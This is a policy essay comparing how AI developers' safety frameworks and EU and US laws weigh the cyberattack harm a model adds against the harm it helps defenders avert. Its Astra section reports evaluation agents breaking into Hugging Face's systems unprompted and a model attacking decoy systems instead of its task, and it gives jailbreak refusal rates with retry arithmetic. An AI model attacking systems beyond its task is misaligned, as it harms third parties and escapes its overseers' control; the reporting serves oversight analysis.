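OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model with High cyber ability removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model with Critical cyber ability can write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

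OpenAI won't release a model that reaches either threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". OpenAI also requires such safeguards while it is still developing a Critical model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework resembles the capped form of lexical priority, because it defines a catastrophe and rules out releases that make one too likely. But it doesn't specify the maximum acceptable probability. In the worked example, public access has a 1% yearly chance of adding $600 billion of harm, so it fails if the maximum is 0.1% and passes if it is 2%. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this version clearly better than the previous one but criticizes the sections on safeguards for setting no level of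 assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The definition of severe harm also leaves out a lot of damage, including the $18 billion a year in ordinary crime that public access would add even without state C. OpenAI writes that its other safety work covers smaller harms, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get enough attention.

Averted harm has almost no place in the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It considers the model's ability, the risks that follow from it, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models, but not the attacks that defenders would prevent. OpenAI commits to contributing to better defensive tools once a model reaches High, and it worries that automated attacks could upset the balance between offence and defence.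 Both are reasons for more precaution and can't justify a riskier release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice, so benefits could still influence the outcome.

OpenAI uses different baselines to decide which abilities to track and which safeguards to require. It tracks a kind of ability only if the resulting harm would be "net new" compared with what people could do without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021. A model is therefore not exempt just because competitors have recently released similar ones. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, however, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements after rigorously confirming this. It must judge that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective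 than the other developer's.

Staying more protective is easy if the other developer has published open weights, because users can remove their safeguards and almost any filter is then an improvement. The clause's protection therefore depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk, and "meaningfully" is as vague as "sufficiently". The clause also raises the problem that led Shevlane and Dafoe to exclude arguments about what others would publish. If five developers each promise to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, the least careful one sets the level for all of them. The public announcement offers some protection against this, because outsiders can dispute the judgement.

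OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It uses a much lower threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The dollar threshold in the first document is at least 200 times higher. Under the second framework, OpenAI deploys a model if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" after allowing for safety margins, but again it publishes no figure for what is acceptable. In deciding whether to accept a risk, it considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of the safeguards, but not the benefits.

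### Anthropic's balance of benefits and costs

Anthropic has written a different rule. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, it says it aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, where it has to explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks.

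Taken literally, this policy means subtracting harms from benefits, with a harm weight of 1. It allows a release that adds a great deal of harm as long as the benefits are larger, and the benefits can include economic growth and scientific research as well as averted attacks. Anthropic doesn't specify a common unit for harms and benefits or say how to treat a small chance of an enormous loss. Anthropic could follow the policy exactly and still be very risk-averse if it counted a catastrophe as a very large harm.

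Before February 2026, Anthropic's rule was closer to a ceiling, committing the company to reduce its models' "absolute risk levels to acceptable levels" whatever other developers did. Anthropic says it changed the rule because of a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

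Anthropic's recommendations for the industry still look like a cap. For biological weapons that experts already know how to make, it says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. No benefit can offset a failure to make that argument. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, so its unconditional commitment is weaker than the cap it recommends for everyone.

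The reasoning about competitors is sound, since a pause by one company reduces total risk only if nobody more careless takes its place. But the argument also adds a new benefit, the value of Anthropic staying among the leading developers. When Anthropic defends a decision partly on the grounds that it contributes little to a high industry-wide risk, it must discuss the benefits of advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy.

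This benefit is very hard to estimate, and most developers probably think they are more responsible than their rivals. Including it when subtracting harms from benefits can easily change the result. In the worked example, a developer with a harm weight of 2 clearly prefers restricted access. It would choose public access instead if it decided that public access was worth an extra $19 billion a year because it kept the company at the frontier, and nobody outside the company could show that this figure was wrong.

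If the argument that Anthropic adds little to the overall risk plays a major role in a decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with those of competitors and admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. OpenAI's clause on competitors is stricter about safeguards, which must stay better than the other developer's, while Anthropic's is stricter about who must approve the decision.

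Anthropic still sets a real cap on risk in one situation, when it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as long as necessary, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises delays if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In both cases a delay would probably reduce total risk, because no careless competitor is about to take Anthropic's place.

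These conditions are narrow. Anthropic has to be confident about what its competitors are doing, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information. "Highly capable" refers to a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model that is exceptional only at hacking doesn't qualify. The July version also clarifies that the threshold isn't met if AI tools are keeping the pace of progress constant, even if progress would be far slower without them.

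In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, give the rewrite a mixed review. They say it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They welcome the Risk Reports but note that these rely largely on self-reporting, and they worry that other companies will use the change to justify weakening their own commitments. That worry is reasonable, because a net-benefit rule with no published estimates restricts a company much less than a limit it has to meet.

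### No threshold for cyberattacks

Anthropic's table of thresholds has four rows. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and one concerns automated research. No row covers cyberattacks, so a model's skill at breaking into computers, however great, doesn't by itself trigger any of the listed safeguards.

One possible reason is the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A $600 billion attack might not meet that definition, but it meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Two companies with identical estimates for state C could therefore reach different conclusions about whether their frameworks apply. Anthropic says its other policies cover risks that this one leaves out.

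Developers can also change their thresholds. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel biological weapons applied to models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse, but the model has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier. The new threshold includes less severe disasters but probably requires a more capable model.

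### Google DeepMind, Meta and the missing tolerances

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to setting a ceiling on expected added harm. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. DeepMind gives no dollar figure for the severe scale or the acceptable level.

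Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, lists catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of them, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly but not be enough on its own, Meta doesn't release it. The word "uniquely" makes this a test of marginal risk, since a model can't uniquely enable what other tools already allow. Meta says more explicitly than OpenAI that it considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to develop and deploy AI. But its thresholds don't mention benefits, so the rule sets a fixed limit on risk, and Meta promises to weigh benefits against risks below that limit.

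*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the companies generally failed to state a quantitative risk tolerance. This is a serious omission for a company that uses a cap or a ceiling, because that number decides close cases. A company that really followed Anthropic's aim wouldn't need a fixed tolerance, since it would accept any risk that brought larger benefits. It would need to state a harm weight and a way of measuring benefits, and a score for risk tolerance may not reflect whether it has done so.

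### Mythos Preview

Anthropic used its discretion when it limited Mythos Preview to vetted organisations in April 2026. No threshold in its policy required this because of the model's hacking ability, and its promises to delay in response to competitors didn't cover hacking. Earlier that month, Anthropic had clarified that it remains free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it thinks them appropriate (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes).

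Anthropic was therefore stricter than its written thresholds. The policy doesn't contain the estimates needed to tell whether it was also stricter than the general aim that benefits should exceed costs. That aim required restricting the model if Anthropic believed that public access would add much more harm than it averted, but if Anthropic thought the two were about equal, it gave extra weight to harm.

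Anthropic later widened access by expanding Project Glasswing in June, when it expected competitors to have similar models within a year. This gives a little more information about which rule it uses. A developer that caps added harm should widen access as attackers find substitutes, because its model then adds less harm. Attackers' substitutes alone shouldn't change the decision of a developer that subtracts harm from benefit. If defenders find substitutes just as quickly, added and averted harm shrink by the same factor, and the ranking of the options stays the same.

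Under subtraction, the timing of a switch from restricted to public access depends on the gap between the rates at which attackers and defenders find substitutes. At Commey's illustrative rates, which are higher for attackers, a developer in the worked example would switch after about 2.2 years with a harm weight of 2, or after about six months with a weight of 1.3. The June expansion added vetted users but stopped well short of public access, so it is compatible with any of these rules. Readers could infer a good deal about a developer's harm weight from its timetable for opening a model if the developer also published its estimates of how quickly each side finds substitutes.

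### Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is a better test, because its framework had rules for a model like this.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's announcement or action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Says it can't rule out Critical cyber ability and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training, keeps its largest planned run on hold and promises to revise the framework |
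| 28 August | Restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a partial pause instead of a full halt, and work that met the stricter controls could continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision of the framework as planned.

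There are two defences of this. The first is that the halt applies to models that have reached Critical ability, and on 7 August OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out that its model had. That defence is fairly weak, because the company writes in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The better defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and it doesn't have to specify them in a revised framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) required the safeguards to prevent malicious users from developing exploits for well-protected systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorisation.

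Still, OpenAI wrote the more important half of the rule, the standard for safeguards, in the weeks when it was preparing to release the model. This defeats much of the point of setting a limit in advance, even though OpenAI kept the 2025 threshold almost word for word.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is the strongest sign that OpenAI treats "sufficiently minimize" as a limit, since the newer model would presumably have brought larger benefits.

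### Were Astra's safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI had good reasons to call Astra Critical. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it also found and exploited two previously unknown ones.

There is less published evidence on safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, requests designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate doesn't measure the share of harm that a safeguard prevents, partly because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries eight times has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for abuse,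 watches for patterns across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, all of which should make repeated attempts harder. It didn't publish an estimate of the remaining chance of severe harm.

OpenAI counts the harm a model can do during testing, which the worked example leaves out. In July, agents in one of its own cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face's systems with no malicious user involved. The company later built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The July incident shows that withholding a model doesn't reduce its added harm to zero, although the table assumes it does. Restricting access to vetted users doesn't prevent harm from testing either.

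### Limiting functions instead of users

Anthropic restricted access to all of Mythos Preview. OpenAI released Astra broadly and limited only its most advanced cyber functions, first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's framework classes giving a function only to trusted users as a type of safeguard, so the programme counts as a way to reduce risk. Helping defenders is a stated aim, but OpenAI doesn't have to show that they benefit.

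This release option lies between public and restricted access in the worked example. Suppose the vetted testers add and avert as much harm as they do under restricted access, while the safeguards let through 10% of the extra harm from full public access and block all of the public's extra defensive work. The option then adds $4.2 billion of expected harm and averts $5.2 billion. Its net benefit is $1.0 billion, less than the $3.19 billion from restricting the model completely.

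Limiting functions is therefore the worse choice on security alone. Under subtraction, it makes sense only if the model's other uses, such as writing and programming, are worth at least $2.2 billion a year. That is very plausible for a widely used model, but the framework doesn't require an estimate of this benefit, and net benefit, as defined here, excludes it.

Under a cap or a ceiling, the developer only has to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. The $5 billion ceiling is met if they let through less than about 14% of the extra harm. The cap of 1 in 1,000 on attacks costing $100 billion is met if they let through up to about 13%, because the damage in state C then stays below $100 billion. OpenAI reasoned this way, asking whether the safeguards were sufficient and publishing no comparison with the benefits.

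OpenAI also accepted that its safeguards would hinder defenders, warning that they would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and could interrupt legitimate security work. A developer using the subtraction rule would count every blocked patch against the safeguards. OpenAI plans to fix the problem but doesn't treat it as a reason to delay the safeguards, which fits a rule that puts limiting harm first.

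### The same choice under different rules

Anthropic wrote a rule that resembles subtraction and OpenAI wrote one that resembles a cap, yet both gave advanced cyber abilities only to vetted users at first. A decision to restrict access therefore doesn't show which rule a developer used. The same is true in the worked example, where restricted access is the best option under a harm weight between 1.14 and 2.59, under minimax regret, under a cap on catastrophe and under a separate ceiling on added harm. It is also best under plain subtraction if the developer thinks the chance of state C is somewhat higher than 1%.

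Further decisions could distinguish between these rules if they were made in circumstances where the rules lead to different choices. The table shows the choice each rule leads to in the original example and in three variations that each change one thing.

| Rule | Original example | State C is impossible | Public access averts $200 billion in state A | Restricted access adds 50% more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
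| Subtraction, harm weight 2 | Restricted | Restricted | Public | Withhold |
| Subtraction, harm weight 1, state C at 2% | Restricted | Public | Public | Restricted |
| Blend with 10% weight on the worst 5% of cases | Restricted | Public | Public | Restricted |
| Minimax regret | Restricted | Public | Restricted | Withhold |
| Cap of 1 in 1,000 on attacks costing $100 billion | Restricted | Public | Restricted | Restricted |
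| $5 billion ceiling on expected added harm | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |

The first column is the same for every rule. Across all four columns, only two rows are identical, because blending in the worst cases has the same effect as using more pessimistic probabilities. Telling those two rules apart would require asking the developer what probability it actually believes.

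The variations also show which claims about a developer are worth checking. If a developer says that it counts benefits, a large enough increase in averted harm should lead it to release a model more widely. If its decisions never respond to such an increase, it is using a cap, a ceiling or something like minimax regret, regardless of its stated policy. Likewise, a developer with a cap on catastrophe should loosen its restrictions once the catastrophic attack becomes impossible, even though ordinary crime would still rise.

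In practice, nobody observes such clean variations. Mythos Preview and Astra differed in abilities, safeguards and the state of the competition, and only the developers know what they estimated in each case. Laws, customers and the cost of running a large model can also lead a company to restrict access for reasons unrelated to attackers or defenders.

A developer could make its rule visible without disclosing anything sensitive about its models. Before it has a model to release, it could publish the decisions it would make in a set of invented cases like these. OpenAI's answers would show roughly what probability of severe harm "sufficiently minimize" allows. Anthropic's would show whether it would accept any added harm that brings a slightly larger benefit, which its policy literally implies but Anthropic probably doesn't intend.

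## Which rules governments and laws use

No AI law or official policy discussed here requires a developer to subtract the harm a model adds from the harm it prevents. The EU and two American states regulate only harm and largely leave developers to decide how much harm is too much. US federal policy promotes AI for defenders but doesn't require anyone to estimate the benefit. In some older fields, such as drug approval, governments openly weigh benefits against risks, and they have had to decide who must prove the benefits.

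### Acceptable risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A risk is systemic if it is specific to abilities at the level of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, through the model's reach or its negative effects on areas such as health and public security. The definition covers only negative effects, so attacks that the model helps defenders prevent can't offset attacks that it enables.

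The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary and was drafted by independent experts. The code's safety chapter requires a developer to identify the model's systemic risks, which must always include large-scale cyberattacks, and to estimate the probability and severity of each in words or numbers. The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable using criteria from its own safety framework. For cyberattacks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer also has to leave a safety margin, for example in case its tests understated the model's abilities or users get around the safeguards.

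If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, for instance by restricting access or adding safeguards. It must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, but it also chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does under the company frameworks.

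The acceptance decision doesn't count benefits, but defence can still affect it in a limited way. The code lists the "offence-defence balance" among the sources of risk, although its only examples concern the number, capacity and motivation of attackers. It also suggests, as a safety measure, offering other people tools to reduce the risks stemming from the model. A developer that gives hospitals a free patching tool could therefore claim a lower risk, but only from attacks that its own model makes possible. In the worked example, quick adoption cuts the added harm of public access from $30 billion to $10 billion. The developer could count that reduction but not the $40 billion of averted harm, because those attacks would have happened without the model.

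The code's introduction encourages safeguards that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting a model's usefulness in medicine. This can influence which safeguard a developer picks, but it doesn't make a higher risk acceptable.

Under the code, a developer whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model can skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access, but it must still show that its own model's risk is acceptable. The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have passed the full assessment, and the developer must know about as much about it as about its own models. GLM-5.2, the open model from June 2026, therefore qualifies only if Z.ai has completed that assessment. These provisions give little support to OpenAI's option to relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release.

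The code does apply marginal risk to theft. A developer doesn't have to follow the code's security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is sensible, since a thief could download the better model instead. But the code compares capabilities in general, and a model that is worse than an open one overall could still be worth stealing if it is better at writing exploits.

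### California, New York and the single incident

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and their safeguards.

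The law sets no maximum probability and doesn't forbid the release of a risky model. A developer could adopt a cap, a ceiling or plain subtraction, as long as it publishes the rule and follows it. The law mentions benefits only in the legislature's opening findings, which call for balancing the technology's benefits against its risks. The findings give medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science as examples of benefits, but not cybersecurity. No duty in the law depends on averted harm, so nobody has to prove it.

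California's $1 billion figure applies to the harm from a single incident, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares it with the harm a release is expected to add over a year. The paper's $12 billion of added harm from ransomware consists of attacks that cost $4 million each, so a yearly total of 12 times California's figure could involve no catastrophic risk in the law's sense. Conversely, a 0.1% yearly chance of one $2 billion attack adds only $2 million to expected yearly harm, but the attack itself is large enough to count. A yearly ceiling of $1 billion may be a good idea, but California did not enact one.

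An earlier draft came closer to counting total harm. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have allowed a court to add up the damage from one gang's attacks. The final law covers only single incidents, though it lowers the required number of victims from 100 to 50.

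The definition is even narrower for cyberattacks. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which criminals direct the model through each step seems to fall outside the definition, even if it costs $600 billion. State C in the worked example would therefore count only if the model acted largely on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the described conduct much better, although the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

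SB 53 also has an unusual baseline. It excludes risks from information that a model provides if the public can get substantially similar information from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information is already available, but not a rival's model. This stops developers from using one another's releases as an excuse, but it also ignores models that attackers already have.

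New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both laws require developers to publish how they set their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the state's attorney general can enforce parts of it.

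The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the burden of avoiding it and the value of the activity. A developer could therefore have argued that its model's help to defenders justified the risk. The amended act dropped this ban, which was also the provision most likely to make a model's benefits count in the release decision.

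These laws will also produce evidence only about harm. Under the amended New York act, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must report it within 24 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California has the same deadline. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, with an analysis of the causes to follow. None of these rules requires a report on how many flaws defenders fixed with a model or how many machines received the patch. In a few years, regulators may have a reasonable record of the harm models added and almost nothing on the harm they prevented, which could make the neglect of defence seem more justified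 than it is.

### American federal policy

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) points out. Federal policy consists mostly of reports, executive orders and voluntary agreements.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* is the report that comes closest to netting AI's help to attackers against its help to defenders. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published it in July 2024 at President Biden's request. NTIA considered the marginal risks and benefits of open weights, meaning those they add compared with closed models and other existing technology. The benefits included security research. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the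 government leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor the evidence and prepare to act.

This approach weighs both sides without an estimate for either, so the default determines the outcome. NTIA put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, whereas under the EU code the developer must show that the risk is acceptable. Two officials, one following each rule, could therefore agree that the evidence is inadequate and still reach opposite decisions about the same model.

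NTIA's default is easier to defend for a model that adds little to what is already available. For a model well ahead of the others, monitoring might show that publishing the weights was a mistake, but that finding would only help with decisions about the next model.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on models with advanced cyber abilities. Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The government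 also helps select those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to check newly found flaws and coordinate patches. These measures are well targeted because they address slow adoption and slow patching.

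This order gives defence a larger role than any other AI policy discussed here, but it treats defence as a goal, not a quantity to estimate. Nobody has to show that early access averts any harm or that the harm it averts is worth the delay. The order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, so it gives the government no power to stop a release, however bad the estimates are. It also sets no minimum head start for the trusted partners. The 30 days are for the government itself, and *The Oracle's Gambit* found that the best windows for defenders were 12 to 24 weeks.

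In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check that the controls work, and make a board committee responsible for enforcing repairs. An auditor can check that a control such as a filter works without asking how much harm is acceptable or how many defenders the filter blocks. Each company therefore still chooses its own rule, and the checks cover only how well it carries out that rule.

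The rules could change. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal Super Intelligence Force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 2027. Baker Botts says the group is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. If courts judge releases by ordinary negligence standards, then after an attack a developer might have to defend how it weighed harms and benefits before release, even though no statute required it to weigh them.

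### Three regimes that weigh both sides

Officials in three older regimes compare benefits with risks case by case. The table gives the main criteria of each.

| Regime | Main criteria | Who decides | Closest aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Defence, intelligence and police work, commerce, relations with allies | A board of federal agencies | Subtraction, with a presumption in favour of disclosure |
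| Review of dangerous pathogen research (2017 framework) | Benefits that justify the risks, no equally effective safer method, a capable laboratory | The funding agency, after a review by its department | Subtraction, plus conditions that every project must meet |
| Drug approval | Proven effectiveness, safety in the intended use, benefits that outweigh risks | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Subtraction that counts only proven benefits |

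#### Keeping or disclosing a software flaw

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Baloo cites as a precedent for netting, to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret so they can use it to spy or collect evidence. The White House divides the interests they weigh into four groups: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and international partnerships.

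Under the 2017 charter, representatives of the agencies try to reach a consensus and vote if they can't. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable and overriding interest in using the flaw. This preference works like a harm weight above 1 on the damage that secrecy causes.

The charter's questions for the board match the formula for averted harm quite closely. Officials ask how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own (*p*₀), whether the vendor will produce an effective patch, and how many users will install it (*i*). With the invented Firefox values, disclosing a flaw averts $280,000 of harm. At equal weights, an agency should keep the flaw secret only if its intelligence value exceeds that amount, and at a weight of 3 only if it exceeds $840,000. If only half of users will install the patch and the other values stay the same, disclosure does net harm, so the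 agency should stay silent even if it has no use for the flaw. The presumption in favour of disclosure therefore makes sense only where most users install patches.

The process is a weaker precedent for AI releases than Baloo suggests. It weighs defence against the government's own offensive use, which officials count as a benefit. In an AI release decision, the offensive uplift goes to criminals and hostile states, whose gains nobody counts as a benefit. The process shows that officials can ask sensible questions about defence without exact figures, but it doesn't establish how much crime they may cause in order to help defenders.

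The American Civil Liberties Union points out that some flaws the government uses don't go through the process. It welcomes the yearly review of flaws kept secret, but worries that intelligence and police interests could routinely outweigh information security. Agencies that want to use a flaw help decide whether to disclose it, and outsiders rarely learn the result. A developer that assesses the benefits of its own product has a similar conflict of interest, although it can at least publish its reasoning.

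#### Dangerous pathogen research

Some laboratories modify viruses to learn which changes would make them spread more easily among people. The results might help scientists prepare vaccines, but a modified virus could escape, or somebody could copy it. In 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund such work. Experts from across the department reviewed each proposal, and the funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health, made the final decision.

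The reviewers applied eight criteria. The potential benefits to society had to justify the risks, which amounts to subtracting risks from benefits without using numbers. There also had to be no feasible, equally effective way to answer the same question with less risk. The scientists and their institution had to show that they could do the work safely, and others had to have judged the science sound. Large expected benefits couldn't make up for an unsafe laboratory. The burden of proof was on the researchers, but they only had to argue persuasively for the benefits, because nobody can run a trial of whether an experiment will help to prevent a pandemic.

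In the worked example, public access passes the two criteria that concern harms and benefits. Its expected net benefit is $6.3 billion, and restricted access isn't an equally effective alternative because it averts only $5.2 billion of harm, compared with $30.0 billion for public access. Because the alternative must be equally effective, a safer option that achieves 95% of the benefit with 10% of the risk doesn't disqualify the riskier one.

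A yes-or-no review is also more lenient than choosing the best option. Public access is better than withholding for harm weights up to about 1.27, but better than restricted access only up to 1.14. At a weight of 1.2, a reviewer who compares the developer's proposal only with withholding would approve public access, although restricted access is better. A regulator of AI releases should therefore ask for a comparison of all the release options.

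These rules have been unsettled since May 2025. A broader policy was about to replace the 2017 framework when Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the new policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Until a new policy takes effect, the pause governs the work it covers. It comes close to a risk ceiling of zero, with no credit for harm the research might prevent.

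The change shows how easily a case-by-case balance can be overturned when neither side has good numbers. Many scientists and politicians disagreed about whether any such research had ever prevented an outbreak, and the framework included no way to settle the question. Supporters of releasing AI models for defence could face the same problem if their only evidence is counts of flaws found.

#### Drug approval

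The FDA has a stricter standard for evidence. Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to provide substantial evidence that it works, from adequate and well-controlled studies. It must also show that the drug is safe for its intended use. Few drugs are harmless, so the FDA interprets "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks. Its reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, and how the company can manage the risks. They explain their judgement in words, and the law doesn't prescribe a formula or a harm weight.

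Until a company has good evidence of a benefit, the FDA in effect sets *c*, the share of claimed benefit accepted in the partial-credit formula for separate thresholds, to zero. Once the company has that evidence, the FDA weighs the proven benefit against the risk. Suppose an AI regulator did the same after a period of restricted access, and the developer could prove only that vetted users had averted $5.2 billion of harm. Public access would then score 5.2 − 23.7 = −$18.5 billion and fail, while restricted access would pass at $3.19 billion. The regulator would approve public access only after the developer had shown that ordinary defenders also benefit.

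Well-controlled studies are possible in cybersecurity, at least on a modest scale. If more organisations apply for early access than a developer can admit, it could admit them in random order and compare the losses of those admitted first with the losses of those still waiting. This would avoid the bias in comparing vetted users with everyone else. Costly attacks are rare, though, so a trial with a few hundred organisations might detect faster patching but not a reduction in the largest losses.

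The FDA sometimes accepts indirect evidence of this kind. For serious diseases, it can grant accelerated approval if a drug improves a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as the size of a tumour, and then require further trials. The number of patched machines could similarly serve as an indirect measure of averted harm. In 2021, however, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared deposits from patients' brains, although its outside advisers were not persuaded that it helped them. The manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024. Counts of flaws found could mislead a regulator in the same way if most of those flaws would never have led to an attack.

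The FDA can also require restrictions as a condition of approval. Some drugs with severe side effects are available only through certified doctors and pharmacies, because the agency concluded that the benefits wouldn't otherwise outweigh the risks. This is close to restricted access, and it gives officials an option between a ban and unrestricted sale.

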